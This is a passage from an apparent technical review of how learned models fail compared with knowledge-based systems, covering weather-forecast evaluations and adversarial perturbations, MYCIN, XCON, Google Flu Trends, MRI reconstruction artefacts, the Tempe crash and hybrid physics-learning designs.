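Differences in the data used to identify records help explain these opposite errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5 as the truth, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, the starting state of the HRES forecast. Both are estimates, and they often disagree. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. HRES-fc0 shows more of the temperature differences around mountains, which ERA5 smooths out.

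A learned model reproduces the characteristics of its training data, so it tends to score well when that data is the reference. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, switching the reference to ERA5 removed much of the learned models' advantage, and the physics-based ensemble became better at predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests, the three models trained only on ERA5 mostly fell behind at the boundary for heat records when the reference was switched to HRES-fc0.

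Weather stations provide only a partly independent check, because both estimates already use their data. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations, and the learned ensembles again did better than the physics-based one, with Brier scores for records 7 to 10% better at three days. However, 50 to 52% of station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based one, so none of these ensembles covered the full range of possible temperatures.

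Zhang and colleagues had mainly scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against HRES-fc0. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that learned models underestimate records is therefore stronger for wind than for heat.

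Correcting each forecast before scoring it can also make the comparison fairer. If a model predicts 37 °C before every 42 °C record and much less on other days, its forecasts of the records are too low but still give useful warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates all the forecasts in the same way and finds GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, including for records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the models similarly informative and attributes most of the conflicting rankings to how each score penalizes miscalibration. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the first paper fits its correction to the same forecasts it evaluates, so a weather service might not achieve the same gain on future records.

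Messori and colleagues conclude in their review that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models do. They excluded preprints, including the studies by Wessel and Van Velthoven and their colleagues, and almost all the evaluations of records they covered used learned models that produce a single forecast rather than an ensemble. Their conclusion probably doesn't extend to learned ensembles' forecasts of record heat.

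### Taking events out of the training data

Weather that sets a local record may still resemble examples in a global model's training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, and the training data covers both cities. To test how a model performs without comparable examples, researchers have to remove them from the data and retrain it.

Messori and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, by Scher and Messori in 2019. It used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a simple example of chaos. The system's state never settles down, but it stays on a butterfly-shaped set of points called an attractor. A neural network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of the attractor from the training data, the network performed very poorly on that part. Someone with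 the three equations could have computed the motion there without any examples.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real weather, training FourCastNet, a learned global model, on data without strong tropical cyclones. The model then did poorly at predicting Category 5 storms, the most intense kind. This is more direct evidence of an extrapolation problem than the comparisons of records, because the experimenters controlled the training data.

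The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was about twice the highest amount for the region in the training data. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dynamically similar events elsewhere in the training data. If they are right, the networks learned something about how such storms work that doesn't depend on location, which is part of what a problem model would provide, but they still had to be trained on storms of comparable strength from somewhere.

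Generating an unseen extreme may be easier than forecasting one. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) removed 96 of the longest and most intense storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from a rainfall generator's training data. The generator still produced storms in the excluded range. But it received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, and a forecaster can't know in advance that a storm will be extreme.

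A warmer climate is a distribution shift that no past record covers. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) compared how several learned models and a physics-based simulation represented a 2017 storm, which had threatened California's Oroville Dam, under warmer and cooler conditions. One learned model, SFNO, lost almost all of the effect of the imposed warming within 24 hours. The test covers older models and treats the simulation as the truth, because nobody can observe the same storm in another climate.

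### Chaos without the butterfly

Weather forecasting is ill-conditioned, so a model's sensitivity to the starting state counts as instability only where it exceeds the atmosphere's own. In ordinary chaos, small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every two days whatever their size, a starting state a thousand times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add 20 more.

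In the atmosphere, tiny errors in small, fast motions appear to grow much more quickly than large errors and then spread to larger scales, so each improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested for it by starting ensembles from almost identical states. In two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In their learned models, small differences grew exponentially at the same rate whatever their initial size. The learned models were therefore chaotic but lacked the butterfly effect, so in this respect they were less sensitive and more stable than the physics-based models.

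Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. To test the idea, they used Lorenz-96, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture, some on only the slow variables and some on both kinds, with longer or shorter intervals between states. Networks trained on slow variables at long intervals forecast well and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every step showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Missing detail may thus explain some of the success of learned models, which learn the typical influence of small motions on large ones without the errors that small motions bring.

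Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, showed the same pattern. Small differences grew slowly with the 24-hour network, and its forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days. Differences grew rapidly with the 1-hour network, but its forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour network also produced more variation at the finest scales than physical limits allow, so some of its sensitivity may be true instability. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this network reproduces the real butterfly effect.

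Neural networks have also been trained to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models break down when run this way, because reversing friction and mixing magnifies every small error. A network trained on ERA5 still predicted the weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. These networks therefore don't contain a faithful copy of the physical equations.

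### Attacks on a forecast

A model in which small differences grow slowly can still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes, just as Szegedy and colleagues' classifiers were despite resisting random noise. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, searched for small changes to GenCast's starting state that would produce false forecasts of extreme weather two days later. They picked 100 cities, each with a random date in 2022, and used gradients to find the changes, much as attacks on image classifiers do. GenCast is a diffusion model that removes noise in 40 steps, which they approximated with two to keep the calculation manageable.

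They limited the added noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the normal error of the short forecast used in data assimilation. They consider this less than the influence of a single satellite. Noise at this limit raised the predicted temperature at the target by an average of 24.6 °C, the wind speed by 30.7 metres per second and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. About a third of the permitted noise was enough to push temperature and wind past the threshold for an extreme event, and rainfall needed even less. In other tests, the attack removed a real cyclone's rain from the forecast and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

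Even a statistical test using a perfect description of the normal noise would have detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rainfall. Real attacks would be harder to carry out than the simulated ones, though. Imgrund and colleagues changed the assimilated state directly, whereas an attacker would have to alter measurements and predict what data assimilation would do to them. The attacker would also need the network's weights and have to keep up the deception as new forecasts came out.

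Imgrund and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier methods for attacking diffusion models, both of which had much less effect. Their results show that GenCast is highly sensitive in certain directions. They did not attack a physics-based model, so the results don't show whether GenCast is more sensitive than HRES or the atmosphere itself. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), which used random disturbances, notes that researchers have published little on how learned models handle imperfect starting states when they forecast hurricane tracks.

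Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a similar search for a different purpose. Hurricane Fiona had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting state in a weather model with computable gradients until the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy. They treat the result as a plausible storm that could help emergency planners. Imgrund and colleagues would call a similar change an attack. The right description depends on whether the real atmosphere would have responded the same way.

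Running a physics-based model from the same altered state would partly test whether the sensitivity comes from the learned model or from the atmosphere. If the physics-based model produced the same false hurricane, at least some of the sensitivity would probably come from the atmosphere. If it didn't, it might still be vulnerable to other changes. Sparse regularisation proved vulnerable when Darestani and colleagues searched for perturbations made specifically for it.

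## Failures recorded in practical use

Accident reports, clinical studies and maintenance records describe failures that turned up in ordinary work, whereas Imgrund and colleagues had to search for the changes that ruined a weather forecast. A single record can show that a failure happens, and often how it happens. It can't show the failure rate, because few people write reports about the scans and journeys that went well. It also can't show whether learned models or knowledge-based systems are safer, because the two rarely did the same job under the same conditions.

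### MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It contained several hundred rules based on specialists' knowledge. Each rule had a *certainty factor*, a number indicating how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. A rule applied only if the certainty of its conditions was above 0.2.

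That cutoff works like the 38-degree threshold for fever. For a rule with a factor of 0.7, conditions with a certainty of 0.21 add support of 0.15, while conditions with a certainty of 0.19 add nothing. A test described in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) suggests that the choice of treatment was less sensitive to small changes. Clancey and Cooper rounded the rules' certainty factors to a handful of values and reran ten meningitis cases. The list of suspected organisms sometimes changed, but the treatment rarely did. Because they didn't alter the patients' data, the test measured only sensitivity to changes in the rules.

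Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, compared MYCIN with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every case, and the researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts judged the prescriptions without knowing that some came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism. It beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which supports only the claim that it was about as good as a specialist.

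Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because each consultation required a long session of typing answers at a terminal. Its best-known failure is therefore hypothetical. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the diarrhoea first. No rule covered fluid loss, because the builders had assumed that a doctor would treat it. MYCIN's answer is stable but wrong because its model of the problem is incomplete.

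### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON every day for years to check customers' computer orders, which were long lists of parts. XCON added missing parts and worked out how everything fitted into the cabinets. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed the first version, called R1. In a trial in late 1979, experts examined R1's output for 50 orders and found 12 pieces of incorrect knowledge, which the developers corrected.

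The early version of XCON had fewer than 800 rules. By 1987, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year. They describe its performance as satisfactory but say that it was getting harder to modify. Because the inference engine picks its next rule from those that match the current state, a new rule can take effect at a point its author didn't foresee. The 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, which is too many to check by hand, although most pairs never interact.

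The cause was a distribution shift, since the company kept selling new products that the old rules didn't cover. The main effect on XCON's maintainers was extra work. An engineer can write a rule for a new product from its specification, whereas a learned model would have had no past orders to learn from on the first day of sales.

### Brittleness and the turn to data

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers a large stock of common-sense knowledge, which he thought expert systems needed to cope with the unexpected. He and his co-authors illustrated the problem with a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty old car, because it has rules about spots but none for checking that the spots are on a patient. In another of their examples, a program approves a car loan for a teenager who claims to have held the same job for 20 years. These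 are illustrations, not logged incidents, but the mechanism behind them is real.

Adding the missing rules takes time. A developer has to interview experts, who often can't explain how they reach their judgements, then write rules, test them on cases and go back to the experts with the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, another pioneer of expert systems, called this the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, estimated that one person typically produces a few rules a day. At three a day, writing XCON's 6,200 rules would take one person more than eight years, and revising half of them each year would take about four people working full time.

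Quinlan offered this as a reason to have computers derive rules from examples. Experts who can't explain a diagnosis can still provide it as an example, and hospitals and companies already had files of past decisions. The designers who turned to data wanted to avoid the work of writing a problem model, and some also hoped to recover one from the examples. Quinlan's decision trees are explicit rules that a person can read, unlike most of the networks that came later.

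### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, one to two weeks late. In 2008, Google began to estimate the current figure from searches. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, describe how they tested 50 million common queries, one at a time, for how well their frequency followed the CDC's past figures. They kept 45 and fitted

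logit(I) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q),

where I is the share of visits, Q the combined share of searches, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). On data held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The Google Flu Trends formula has only two parameters, but choosing the queries gave the method far more freedom to fit the data. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, point out that the developers were matching 50 million queries to 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to fit by chance. Others fitted because they were seasonal, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. The developers had removed these searches, but doing so required human knowledge about flu and worked only for coincidences that someone recognised.

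Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised the model. The new version overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues compared it with a simple model that used only the time of year and two-week-old CDC figures.

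| Estimate | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
| --- | --- |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Old CDC figures and time of year | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

The simple model was also fitted to data, so its success doesn't show that knowledge-based systems are better. But it did use two facts that anyone who studies flu knows, that this week's level is close to the recent level and that the disease is seasonal. The last row shows that the searches also contained useful information, which Google could have used better by correcting its estimates against each new CDC report.

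Lazer and colleagues consider changes to Google's search engine a likely cause of the overestimates. Google had started to suggest related searches, and later to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes, like heavy news coverage, could lead healthy or mildly ill people to make more flu searches. This would have changed the relation between searching and being ill, a distribution shift that Google partly caused. Outsiders couldn't determine how much each cause contributed because Google had not published the 45 queries.

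### Deep Resolve Boost

Siemens Healthineers sells Deep Resolve Boost, which uses neural networks to reconstruct images from shortened MRI scans. Studies of it involve real patients, unlike the simulated attacks on research networks. *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, compared accelerated scans with standard ones. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and unchanged or better than in the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. Yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Iagaru and colleagues quote these results as evidence that hallucinations are not rare.

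A sequence is a series of images taken with one set of scanner settings, and a patient's examination usually includes several. A percentage of cases therefore can't be compared directly with a percentage of sequences. The 95.7% and 84.8% figures are both percentages of sequences. If they refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of them contained a new artefact and still looked as good as or better than the standard scan. Overall quality ratings are evidently a poor way to find such artefacts.

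"Artefact" covers every kind of flaw in an image, so the 84.8% is not a rate of false lesions or wrong diagnoses. Some flaws did resemble disease. In two patients, the accelerated images had less noise than the standard ones but showed abnormal spots in the temporal lobes. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions there. A radiologist with only the accelerated sequence would not have had those images to check against.

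Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024) describe a single case in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*. A 30-year-old man with hip pain had a conventional scan that took 3 minutes 3 seconds and an accelerated one that took 2 minutes 3 seconds. The conventional images showed an intact joint. The accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling away from the head of the thigh bone, along with a more diffuse defect, on at least 11 consecutive images. Random noise would be unlikely to produce the same damage on that many images, so a radiologist would have little reason to doubt the finding.

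The network may not be the only cause. The accelerated scan also recorded fewer measurements, took each once instead of twice, and used pixels with about a quarter of the area. Showing that the network alone was at fault would require reconstructing the same accelerated measurements by a conventional method. Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional image as the truth and regard the damage as false, but they report no surgical inspection of the joint, so the finer scan could conceivably have picked up something real.

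Velling, Brix and colleagues (2025) report in a conference poster that repeating measurements didn't improve Deep Resolve Boost images and sometimes made them worse. They advise keeping the number of repeats below the acceleration factor to avoid losing signal. The hip scan used one measurement and an acceleration factor of three, which met that condition, so this fault doesn't explain the false cartilage damage.

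The type of failure in these cases is also hard to identify. The hip or the brain may have differed from the training scans, which would be distribution shift. Alternatively, the measurements may have fitted both a healthy joint and a damaged one, and the network produced the wrong one because it better matched its learned description of plausible images. Bosbach and colleagues ask for access to the training data, which would help to separate these explanations. Nobody tested whether a small change to the measurements would have removed the damage, so there is no evidence of instability in the strict sense.

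A more favourable study of the same product family, *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, covered 26 patients and 113 pairs of sequences. Four neuroradiologists rated the images on a five-point scale without knowing which scans were accelerated. Hakim and colleagues also found good overall quality. However, 26 patients is a small sample for finding rare errors. If one patient in 20 had a false lesion, a study of that size would include no such patient about a quarter of the time.

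Research on newer methods will not supply the missing rates soon. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed 263 studies, of which 63 stated how much they accelerated the scan. Only 17 of those 63 recorded any assessment by a human reader. Nine of the 14 studies with at least eightfold acceleration, where the network has to fill in the most missing data, recorded none. The review extracted these data at screening level and treats the counts as lower bounds.

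### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

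Automated cars combine learned and hand-written parts. Learned components typically label the objects that the sensors detect, and other software predicts where each object will go and plans the car's path. In Tempe, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her shortly afterwards.

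| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or none |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels are an imperfect example of instability because, although the object was a woman with a bicycle throughout, the sensor readings also changed as the car approached. The label changes were dangerous because the program was designed to stop using the object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever its label changed. Someone crossing at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, and two positions are enough to show this movement. With only one position after each new label, the program treated the object as stationary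 or assumed that it would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

The system never assigned the label "pedestrian". The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, who cross a road away from a crossing. The problem model was incomplete in the same way as MYCIN's, which omitted fluid loss, and a more stable classifier would not have added the missing case.

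Another written rule used up most of the remaining time and made the whole car less safe. Uber's developers wrote it because one part of the car was unreliable and they worried about false alarms. When the program detected an emergency, the rule held back hard braking for one second, which in this case began 1.2 seconds before impact. After that, the rules allowed maximum braking only if it could still prevent the collision, which it no longer could. The car sounded a warning, began to slow gently, and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

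The NTSB nevertheless gave the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The board also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its test drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The technical faults explain why the car didn't stop by itself, but Uber had never assumed that it always would.

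The crash also allows a rare comparison with a second system, though only in simulation. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system active, under 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The comparison is limited because Volvo was testing its own product and because a production braking system has a much narrower task than driving.

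Uber later removed the one-second delay and revised its tracking software. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake with more than four seconds left. Success on the case that prompted the repair is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual road users. Similarly, training KataGo against one encirclement did not protect it from the next.

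## Designs that combine a problem model with learning

If learned systems are unstable because they lack a problem model, adding one should make them more stable. Designers have built hand-written knowledge into networks, combined it with a network's output during reconstruction, used networks to correct physical simulators, and written programs that check a network's answers. How much this helps depends on whether the knowledge is correct and whether it determines what the network would otherwise infer from its training data.

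### When knowledge lowers error

Knowledge helps learning by ruling out functions. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Informed Machine Learning*, split a trained model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible model, into four parts:

excess error = E_app + E_inf + E_est + E_opt.

E_app arises because even the best function in the chosen family may not be the true one. E_est comes from choosing a function by its fit to a limited number of examples, and E_opt comes from a training procedure that misses the best fit. Knowledge shrinks the family, which usually lowers E_est because fewer wrong functions can fit the examples by chance. But if the knowledge rules out the best function in the family, it adds another error, E_inf, which more examples don't remove.

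The falling ball example shows both effects. Suppose someone knows that the fall time has the form t = c√h but doesn't know c. Fitting c to the two timed drops gives 0.452, which correctly predicts the fall time from 100 m. Now suppose the object is a feather that almost immediately reaches a steady speed of 1 metre per second, so it takes about 1 s to fall 1 m and 10 s to fall 10 m. The table gives predictions for 100 m after fitting to drops from 1 m and 10 m.

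| Object | True time | Fitted t = c√h | Fitted straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 11.2 s |
| Feather | 100 s | 30 s | 100 s |

The feather's fall follows the line, which uses no knowledge of falling, rather than the square-root rule. Timing more drops wouldn't correct the rule, because no value of c fits them all.

Oneto and colleagues tested the case where knowledge helps on two small problems. In one, they fitted polynomials to a damped oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring, and predicted its motion outside the observed range. A penalty for violating the equation of motion greatly improved these predictions. In the other, the test error fell as they supplied more of the slopes of a zigzag curve. All of this knowledge was correct, so the experiments don't measure the effect of wrong knowledge. The theory also concerns average error, not the worst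 response to a small change in the input, so it doesn't show whether knowledge makes a model more stable.

### One step of an unrolled network

An *unrolled network* is the usual way to build a forward model into a learned reconstruction method. The designer takes an iterative method such as total-variation minimisation, fixes the number of iterations and treats each one as a block of network layers. A small network replaces the hand-written rule about plausible images, and training adjusts all the blocks together. In a typical design, one iteration is

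z = x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax), followed by x ← z + N(z).

The first part compares the real measurements y with those that the current image x would produce. Aᵀ spreads any difference back over the pixels that contribute to it. η is a step size, and N is the learned correction.

Suppose the scanner that measures two sums from a row of four pixels reads 0 and 10, and the iteration starts from an empty image. The second predicted sum is 10 too low, so with η = 0.5 the first part of the iteration adds 5 to each of the last two pixels, giving (0, 0, 5, 5). A network trained on images with single bright spots might change this to (0, 0, 9, 0). The second sum is then 1 too low, so the next iteration adds 0.5 to each of the last two pixels before the network corrects the image again.

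The comparison with the measurements keeps the sums close to the readings, but (0, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 5) both pass it, so the learned step alone determines which one the network produces. A network such as MRI-VN can therefore contain the physics of the scanner and still be unstable, as Antun and colleagues found. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same weakness in MoDL, another unrolled network, which reproduced inserted details well but failed under adversarial perturbations.

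### FIRENETs

The missing part is a reliable rule for choosing among images that fit the measurements. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen use wavelet sparsity as this rule. Their FIRENETs ("fast iterative restarted networks") are also unrolled, but each block performs a step of sparse regularisation. According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, an earlier version of the paper, the algorithm also restarts and reweights the iterations, which makes them converge much faster.

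The guarantee covers any image x and measurements y for which two quantities are small: the part of x that isn't sparse, and the mismatch between Ax and y. If their sum is at most δ, the network's error is at most a constant times

δ + e⁻ⁿ,

where the number of layers grows in proportion to n. The second term shrinks quickly, to 0.007 for n = 5 and 0.00005 for n = 10. After that, the error is limited by the measurements and by how well the image fits the assumption. The theorem requires a version of the robust null space property, without which there may be no algorithm that finds a good network.

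The researchers also attacked a FIRENET, using the same brain image and sampling pattern as in their attack on AUTOMAP. The perturbations were at least as large as those that ruined AUTOMAP's image, and they tuned the search for them much more carefully, but the reconstruction stayed stable. In another test, a FIRENET both reproduced a small line of text and withstood worst-case perturbations. Two U-nets trained on ellipses, one with noise and one without, each did only one of these.

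FIRENETs are good evidence that a complete problem model can make a network stable. However, an algorithm computes their weights from the forward model and the sparsity assumptions, without training images. This makes a FIRENET closer to a knowledge-based system implemented as a network, and weaker evidence for combining knowledge with learning.

In one experiment, Colbrook and colleagues combined the two approaches by using AUTOMAP's damaged image as the starting point for a 25-layer FIRENET. The combination produced a good image and withstood a new attack. But the added layers received the original measurements as well as AUTOMAP's image, so they could have reconstructed the brain image without AUTOMAP. The experiment therefore shows that these layers can repair AUTOMAP's output, but not that AUTOMAP contributed anything useful.

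### Correcting a network's leftovers

The ACID scheme, by Wu and colleagues, keeps a large trained network and surrounds it with hand-written steps. It begins with the network's own reconstruction and then repeats four operations:

1. Compute the measurements that the current image would produce, and subtract them from the real ones.
2. Give the remainder to the network, which turns it into a correction image.
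3. Add a scaled version of the correction to the current image.
4. Shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels towards zero, and set the smallest ones to zero.

Unlike an unrolled network, ACID does not require all its steps to be trained together. It runs the same network 100 times for a CT image and 300 times for an MRI image, and each run reuses the same memory, so the network can be large.

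Wu and colleagues explain the convergence by assuming that the network's error is always smaller than the image it should reconstruct. Suppose the error is at most half the size of that image. The first reconstruction then leaves an error at most half as large as the body image. The next round reconstructs this error and removes at least half of it, as does each later round. After ten rounds, less than 0.1% of any error that affects the measurements would remain. Errors in the null space do not affect the measurements, so these rounds cannot correct them, and the scheme relies on the network and the sparsity step to keep them small.

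The assumption is easy to satisfy for ordinary scans, since a network that returned a black image would have an error exactly as large as the image. It is more doubtful for the remainders, which look nothing like the bodies in the training set. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption for the remainders and acknowledge that a full analysis is still missing.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, ACID corrected each kind of failure that Antun and colleagues had found. Inserted words that Ell-50 and DAGAN had blurred became readable, and extra measurements improved the images instead of making them worse. ACID also stabilised AUTOMAP and MoDL. When Wu and colleagues attacked the whole scheme in five cases, with perturbations larger than those used against the networks alone, the inserted words remained clear. Removing any one of the network, the sparsity step or the repetition lowered image quality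 considerably, so the network contributed to the results here.

The weakest part of this evidence is the tuning. Wu and colleagues used 11 different combinations of settings for their 23 test cases. For one CT image, they set the value that controls the size of the corrections to 0.76, but they raised it to 60 when they added noise to the same image. A hospital doesn't have the true image, so it can't find the right value by comparing the result with it. The attack on the whole scheme was also more complicated than an attack on a single network, so it may have missed worse perturbations.

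### Learned descriptions of images

A diffusion model learns only what images look like, and the forward model comes in during reconstruction. Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, trained a closely related network on 14,539 brain images. To reconstruct a scan, their program starts from random noise and repeats

x ← x + η[ f(x) + Aᴴ(y − Ax)/(γ² + σ²) ] + √(2η) ζ.

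Here f(x) is the learned part, the direction of change that makes x more like the training images. The next term moves x towards agreement with the measurements, with Aᴴ in place of Aᵀ. The noise level σ and a setting γ, which shrinks to zero, determine the strength of this term. Because ζ is fresh random noise, different runs give different images.

Jalal and colleagues compared this method with MoDL and E2E-VarNet, two networks that contain the forward model and are trained *end to end*, that is, to turn measurements into finished images. They also compared it with sparse regularisation using wavelets and with the untrained ConvDecoder. All the methods had been trained or tuned on brain scans.

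When the sampling lines changed from vertical to horizontal, the generative method kept its quality, while E2E-VarNet produced visible artefacts and MoDL did better than E2E-VarNet. On abdominal scans, the generative method, MoDL and the wavelet method still performed well, but E2E-VarNet and ConvDecoder became much worse. The change to knee scans was the hardest for every method, and the generative method did best at two- and fourfold acceleration. The methods differed more here than in the study by Darestani and colleagues, where all methods lost similar amounts of performance under distribution shift.

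Both end-to-end networks include the scanner's physics, and Jalal and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the maps of what each receiving coil detects, which are part of the forward model. MoDL computes these maps with a standard algorithm, whereas E2E-VarNet estimates them with a network trained along with the rest. The learned maps improve reconstructions of familiar scans but fail on unfamiliar ones. A network with a fixed equation for the scanner can therefore still be exposed to distribution shift if it learns some of the quantities in that equation. MoDL coped with abdominal scans here, although it had failed under adversarial perturbations in Wu and colleagues' tests.

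A theorem suggests why a description learned from brain images can work for images of abdomens. Suppose the learned description gives a total probability of q to images similar to the true one. The number of measurements needed for a good reconstruction grows only with ln(1/q), so making those images a billion times less probable increases the number needed by about 21 times a constant. If q is zero, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of measurements. Data can therefore correct vague knowledge, but not a strict rule that is wrong, like the square-root formula for the feather.

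The proof assumes that each measurement combines all the pixels with random weights, but MRI measurements don't do this. Jalal and colleagues point out that the result doesn't hold for MRI in general, because a scan may record none of the frequencies that an image contains. The proof therefore doesn't cover the good results on abdomens, which come from experiments.

Jalal and colleagues also ran the random reconstruction 48 times on a knee with a torn meniscus and found that the variation between the results was a good guide to the size of the error at each pixel. The tear was visible, although the network had been trained only on brain scans. The method took 16 minutes for a scan that the end-to-end networks reconstructed in seconds. The researchers tested changes in sampling and anatomy but not worst-case perturbations.

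### Weather models with learned parts

In weather forecasting, the problem model is a working simulator, so designers can add learning to it piece by piece. In *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) classify these designs by how information flows between the parts. In the most tightly coupled designs, the physical and learned parts influence each other at every step. In looser ones, the output of one part guides the other, or a network corrects the forecast after the simulator has finished.

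NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, is of the first type. A conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air, and at each step a network adds the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. The developers trained the network inside the running simulation, so the training accounted for how an error in one step changes the network's inputs at the next, which training on single steps would miss. Kochkov and colleagues found NeuralGCM competitive with purely learned models for forecasts of one to ten days, and its simulated climate stayed realistic for decades when they supplied the sea temperatures. But they report that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different climates. The network's corrections may not hold in a warmer world, even though the equations of motion do.

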